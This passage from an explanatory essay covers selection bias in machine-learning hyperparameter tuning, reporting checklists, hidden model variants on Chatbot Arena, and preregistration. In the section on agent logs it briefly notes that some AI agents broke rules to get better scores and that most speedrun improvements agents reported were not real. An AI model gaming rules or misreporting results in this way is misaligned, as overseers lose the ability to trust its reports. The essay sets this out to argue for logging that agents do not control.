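The same paper gives the best acceptance threshold for a single decision when the noise is independent. If proposed changes have an average true effect μ, a spread s and a measurement error e, a change is worth keeping when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². This threshold is zero if changes are neutral on average. Suppose instead that changes lower accuracy by 1 point on average, with a spread of 2 points and a measurement error of 3. The threshold is 2.25 points, while a significance test at the 1% level requires 7, so a search that used the test would throw away many changes worth keeping.

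These results concern which changes to keep during a search, which is a different problem from deciding which improvements to report in a paper or contest. A search can recover from a useless change because a later trial may replace it, but a reader who adopts a reported improvement has no later trial to correct the mistake. It is therefore reasonable to use a lenient rule during the search and apply the strict rule only to the final recipe.

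Small gains can also be combined to pass a strict test with fewer runs. Suppose ten changes each lower the NanoGPT loss by 0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 between runs. Confirming one of them takes about 205 runs with the change and 205 without it. If the gains add up, the ten changes together lower the loss by 0.005, and three or four runs with them and as many without are enough. The 20 changes from Karpathy's loop were tested together in a similar way and sped up a larger model. OpenAI highlights a Parameter Golf entry that combined the gains of several earlier submissions and then made a deeper model work. But a bundle can include useless or harmful changes, so it needs pruning, as the agents' recipes in the Prime Intellect experiment did.

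Faster training also weakens the objection. Testing a single gain of 0.0005 takes about 74 GPU-hours at the speed of the May 2026 record, but would take about six at 6.7 seconds per run with the same noise.

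## What should researchers report about their tuning?

A reader who wants to know how much luck a reported gain may contain needs facts that only the researcher has. A correction for many comparisons requires the number of candidates, and the formula for selection bias also requires the size of the noise. The researcher should report the following for the new method and for every baseline:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
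|---|---|
| The search space: which hyperparameters, over which ranges | The choice of ranges alone can decide which method wins |
| The search method | Others can repeat a random search but can rarely retrace hand tuning |
| The number of trials, including failed and abandoned ones | Each trial was another chance of a lucky score |
| The rule that picked the winner | The best single run is more inflated than the best average over several seeds |
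| How often the researcher scored the test set | A test set that influences choices becomes a second validation set |
| The number of seeds and the spread of their scores | A gain smaller than the spread may be noise |
| The compute, for each run and in total | It shows who can afford the method, and whether the trial count is plausible |
| Where the untuned settings came from | Someone else may have tuned them on the same data |

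Trial counts are most useful when they list configurations and seeds separately. Suppose all configurations are equally good and scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If 200 runs cover 200 configurations, the best score is about 0.8 points too high on average. If they cover 20 configurations with ten seeds each, the highest ten-seed average is only about 0.2 points too high.

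### A completed example

Papers often describe tuning in a single sentence, such as "We tuned hyperparameters on the validation set and report the best results." This leaves open whether the researchers tuned the baseline, how many trials they ran, and whether "best" means the best configuration or the best seed. For the image classifier with a new layer from the opening example, an invented paper could instead print this:

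> We tuned the learning rate (0.003 to 0.3) and weight decay (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²) by random search on a log scale. We tried 60 configurations of the baseline and 60 of the network with the new layer, each with one seed. For each network, we retrained the best five configurations with four new seeds and kept the one with the highest average accuracy over the new runs on 5,000 validation images. Before this search, we made 45 exploratory runs with the new layer, 12 of which crashed, and abandoned two other versions of it. All other settings come from the baseline's published recipe. We then froze both recipes, trained each with ten new seeds and scored these 20 networks once on the test set. Accuracy averaged 94.31% with the layer (standard deviation 0.15) and 94.12% without it (0.14). The 225 runs took about 18 GPU-hours on one A100.

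The gain is 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.065, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation. A sceptical reader can also see that the new layer got 45 exploratory runs that the baseline did not, and that the researchers chose among three versions of the layer. The error bars cover only the seeds, so they don't show how much the gain would change on another 10,000 test images.

### What the checklists require

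The checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has the widest reach of those compared here. NeurIPS (2021) based it partly on an earlier reproducibility checklist for machine learning. Under the 2026 rules, NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist before review. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to 16 questions, and three of these bear directly on tuning:

- Question 6 covers the training details, including the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them.
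- Question 7 covers error bars. Authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, such as the initial weights or the data split.
- Question 8 covers compute. Authors should give the amount for each experiment and the total, and disclose whether the whole project took more, for example because of failed experiments that the paper leaves out.

None of the questions covers the number of trials, the search ranges or the use of the test set, and there is no separate question about tuning baselines. Authors can also answer no, for instance because error bars would take too much compute, and a no is generally not a reason for rejection.

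The older checklist in *Show Your Work*, by Dodge, Card and colleagues, is more specific about the search. The same paper includes a survey of 50 randomly chosen papers with modelling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing:

| Item | NeurIPS 2026 | *Show Your Work*, 2019 | Share of EMNLP 2018 papers that reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hyperparameter values | Yes | Yes | 74% |
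| Validation accuracy | Not named | Yes | 24% |
| Computing hardware | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Running time | Yes | Yes | 14% |
| Search strategy | Yes, as how authors chose the values | Yes | 14% |
| Number of trials | Not named | Yes | 10% |
| Search ranges | Not named | Yes | 8% |

Most of these papers reported their best hyperparameter settings, which readers need to rerun the model. Few reported the search ranges or the number of trials, without which readers can't judge whether the improvement was luck. The conference accepted all 50 papers, so its reviewers evidently did not require this information.

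Later checklists draw on the one from *Show Your Work*. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language-processing conferences, based its current checklist largely on that one, the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, and a checklist on data use. The language-processing association NAACL required authors at its 2021 conference to report the validation score beside each test score, according to its *Reproducibility Checklist*. A large gap between the two scores is a sign of selection bias.

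*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning to investigate other subjects, such as disease or voting. These studies often have small datasets, where overtuning is most common. Nineteen researchers from computer science, the social sciences, biomedicine and other fields agreed on the checklist, which is meant for authors, referees and journals. It includes questions on how researchers selected and tuned the reported model and whether they compared it with suitable baselines.

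*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) has the best of these templates for comparing methods. Researchers fill in the hyperparameter ranges for each algorithm, the tuning budget and the tuning seeds, of which the template recommends at least five. They also confirm that every method had the same budget and that algorithms that share a hyperparameter used the same range for it, or explain why not.

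Reporting is weakest for baselines. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) examined papers that use neural networks to find faults in software. It found that 94% omitted the hyperparameter ranges searched for the baselines, and none gave the best values found. According to the study, readers of such papers can't tell whether the baselines were tuned properly. Some researchers may have tuned them without reporting it, but other studies found that tuning a neglected baseline can remove most of a reported gain.

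### Private trials on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of undisclosed selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their direct contests.

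In early 2025 the site let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the one they chose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. From January to March they used an automated script to collect 5,864 contests and ask each model who it was. They found 27 private models that identified themselves as Meta's, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had ten private models, while academic laboratories had none. The count is approximate because it relies on the models' replies and 14 private models could not be identified.

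Meta then published one model, which ranked second, according to the NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. This was not the model that Meta released for public download. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that the ranked model was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

#### How much did private testing help?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who publishes the best of several variants, with scores drawn from a bell curve centred on 1,200 points. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than with a single variant. (A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't fit this result.) Arena's operators objected that the researchers had picked the width of the bell curve arbitrarily, and that the width determines the size of the gain. They calculated that 50 variants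 with 3,000 votes each would raise the score by only about 11 points.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues give a standard error of 6.3 points for a score based on 3,000 votes. They estimate that the top-scoring of 50 variants would lead by about 18 points if all the variants were identical, and by about 56 if their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. Both estimates use an approximation that is too high for 50 variants. The exact value, m(50) = 2.25, lowers them to 14 and 47. By the formula for the winner's lead, about 43 of the 47 points are real and 4 are luck.

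So if the variants really differ, private testing mostly helps a developer find the model that voters like best. The operators consider this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But a developer with 50 attempts has tuned on the leaderboard itself, and the ranking does not adjust for this when comparing that developer with a rival who had one attempt. Arena's voters may also have different preferences from other users.

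Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. Two identical copies of one of their models scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The operators replied that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

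Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, and the operators were defending their own leaderboard.

#### What changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every variant's score and set a public limit, such as three variants per developer at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, still lets every developer test several variants and get the results privately. It instead treats the score of a model released after such a test as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

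New votes work like confirmation runs, but they remove the luck completely only if the score excludes the old votes. If 3,000 old votes stay in the average with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the luck remains, or about 7 of the operators' 11 points. The policy also doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants. LMArena's earlier post, *Celebrating Community Impact*, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, but these totals don't distinguish a developer who had one attempt from one who had 27.

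#### Judging a claim without the count

Even when a developer keeps the number of variants secret, a reader can calculate the largest number at which a model's lead over a rival would still be significant. Yang and Chen (2026) do this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, borrowing the idea from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who in 1979 asked how many unpublished failures would cancel a published result.

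How much trying more variants raises the required lead depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. In one calculation, 27 variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. Reporting the scores of all the trials is therefore more informative than reporting only their number, because a reader could estimate the correlation from the scores.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, the lead was not significant even assuming no hidden variants. The top model's lead was significant under that assumption. It would remain significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants, or only eight after allowing for errors in the estimated inputs, but not with 27. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead near the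 top would remain significant with 27.

For most neighbouring ranks, the limited number of questions is a bigger problem than secret trials. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark scores, so Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of variants and a record of how developers fixed the set.

### Trials that are hard to count

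Even an honest researcher may not know how many trials went into a result, because it is easy to overlook runs that were stopped after two minutes or repeated after a bug fix. A workable rule is to count every run whose score a person or agent saw before the final choice. Total compute is a useful check because the computer system usually records it. If the invented paper's 225 runs took 18 GPU-hours but the project used 60, the trial count leaves out most of the compute.

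The trials behind inherited settings are harder to count. A researcher who starts from the current NanoGPT speedrun record can truthfully report no tuning, even though contestants selected its settings over more than two years. If the contestants used the same validation text as the researcher, the researcher's score includes some of their luck. The researcher can't reconstruct all those trials, but can report which recipe they started from and which data was used to select it.

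No single paper can report all the trials run by a research community. Suppose 200 groups each test one worthless idea and accept it if the result is significant at the 5% level. About ten will succeed by luck. If only these ten publish, each paper can truthfully report a single trial and still be wrong. Complete reporting in each paper doesn't help with this problem, but having another group repeat the experiment or testing on new data does.

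### Can agent logs make reporting complete?

Complete records are much more practical to keep when an AI agent does the tuning. The program that launches the runs can write one line for each, with the code version, configuration, seed, dataset, score, GPU time and whether the run finished. A short script can turn these lines into a tuning statement like the one above. Prime Intellect has published run logs from its speedrun agents, so outsiders can inspect the failed runs as well as the record-setting ones.

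A tuning log is complete only if it covers every session. In Prime Intellect's comparison of 18 models, the log of a model's best session alone would omit a round of selection. The agent should not control the log, since some agents have broken rules to get better scores. A separate program that holds the test labels can count requests for test scores.

The agent's notes are a less reliable record than the scores, because most of the speedrun improvements that agents reported in the study by Shi and colleagues were not real. A summary written by the agent would repeat such errors.

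### What preregistration could add

A log describes what researchers did, while in a preregistration they publicly commit to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. Clinical trials have long required this, and psychologists adopted it after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

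In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes preregistering studies that treat language models like human test subjects, for instance by having them play economic games. These experiments are as easy to repeat as short training runs. To show how this can mislead, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 reasonable versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

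Vaccaro's template requires researchers to specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome and the statistical test. It also requires them to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and which models they tried. The template allows them to adapt the design between stages if they write down the rules for doing so beforehand.

When researchers tune hyperparameters, it is natural to preregister after the search and before the confirmation runs. They would publish the frozen code for the new method and the tuned baseline, the number of seeds, the statistical test and the smallest gain they would count as a success. This would prevent an entrant in a speed contest from adding runs until the average passes. Researchers could also register the hyperparameter ranges and tuning budgets for both methods before the search, without having to predict which configuration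 will perform best.

Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer discourages people from trying versions until one works. The reply is sound, but cheap runs also make cheating easy. A researcher can secretly do the confirmation runs first and register the plan only if they succeed. Having to disclose pilot work makes this riskier, because the researcher would have to lie outright. A firmer safeguard is to have someone else do the runs with new seeds, as in the LoRA speedrun.

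Another objection is that open code already lets anyone check a result. Vaccaro answers that code for the final experiment lets others repeat only that experiment and does not show the versions the researchers abandoned. Researchers can still report unexpected discoveries under strict plans if they label them as exploratory, which answers the worry that such plans would suppress them.

The evidence that preregistration works is encouraging but indirect. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting. But careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so preregistration may not explain all of the difference.

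### Objections to fuller reporting

One objection is that reporting tuning is a burden, especially for small groups. Tuning many baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks, as the study of fault-prediction papers acknowledges, but reporting takes far less work. A group that lacks the resources to tune a baseline can say so in one sentence, and readers can then discount the gain. Logs reduce the reporting work further, although researchers still have to record the ideas they tried by hand.

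Companies also have a fair reason to withhold some details, since search ranges and compute totals can reveal how they build their models. NeurIPS lets authors withhold code because it is proprietary. The number of variants and the rule for choosing among them reveal much less. A leaderboard's operators already know how many variants each developer tested, so they could publish those counts without describing the models.

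Readers can do rough calculations with reported tuning numbers, though the hardest objection to answer is that nobody will use them. Reviewers accepted the EMNLP papers without these numbers, and readers can't turn a trial count into an exact correction unless they also know the noise and the correlation between trials. But they can estimate the selection bias from the number of trials and the spread between seeds, and with the scores of all trials, they can plot expected validation performance for both methods. Even without any calculation, a reader has good reason to doubt a gain of 0.3 points if a paper discloses 500 trials for its new method and five for the baseline.
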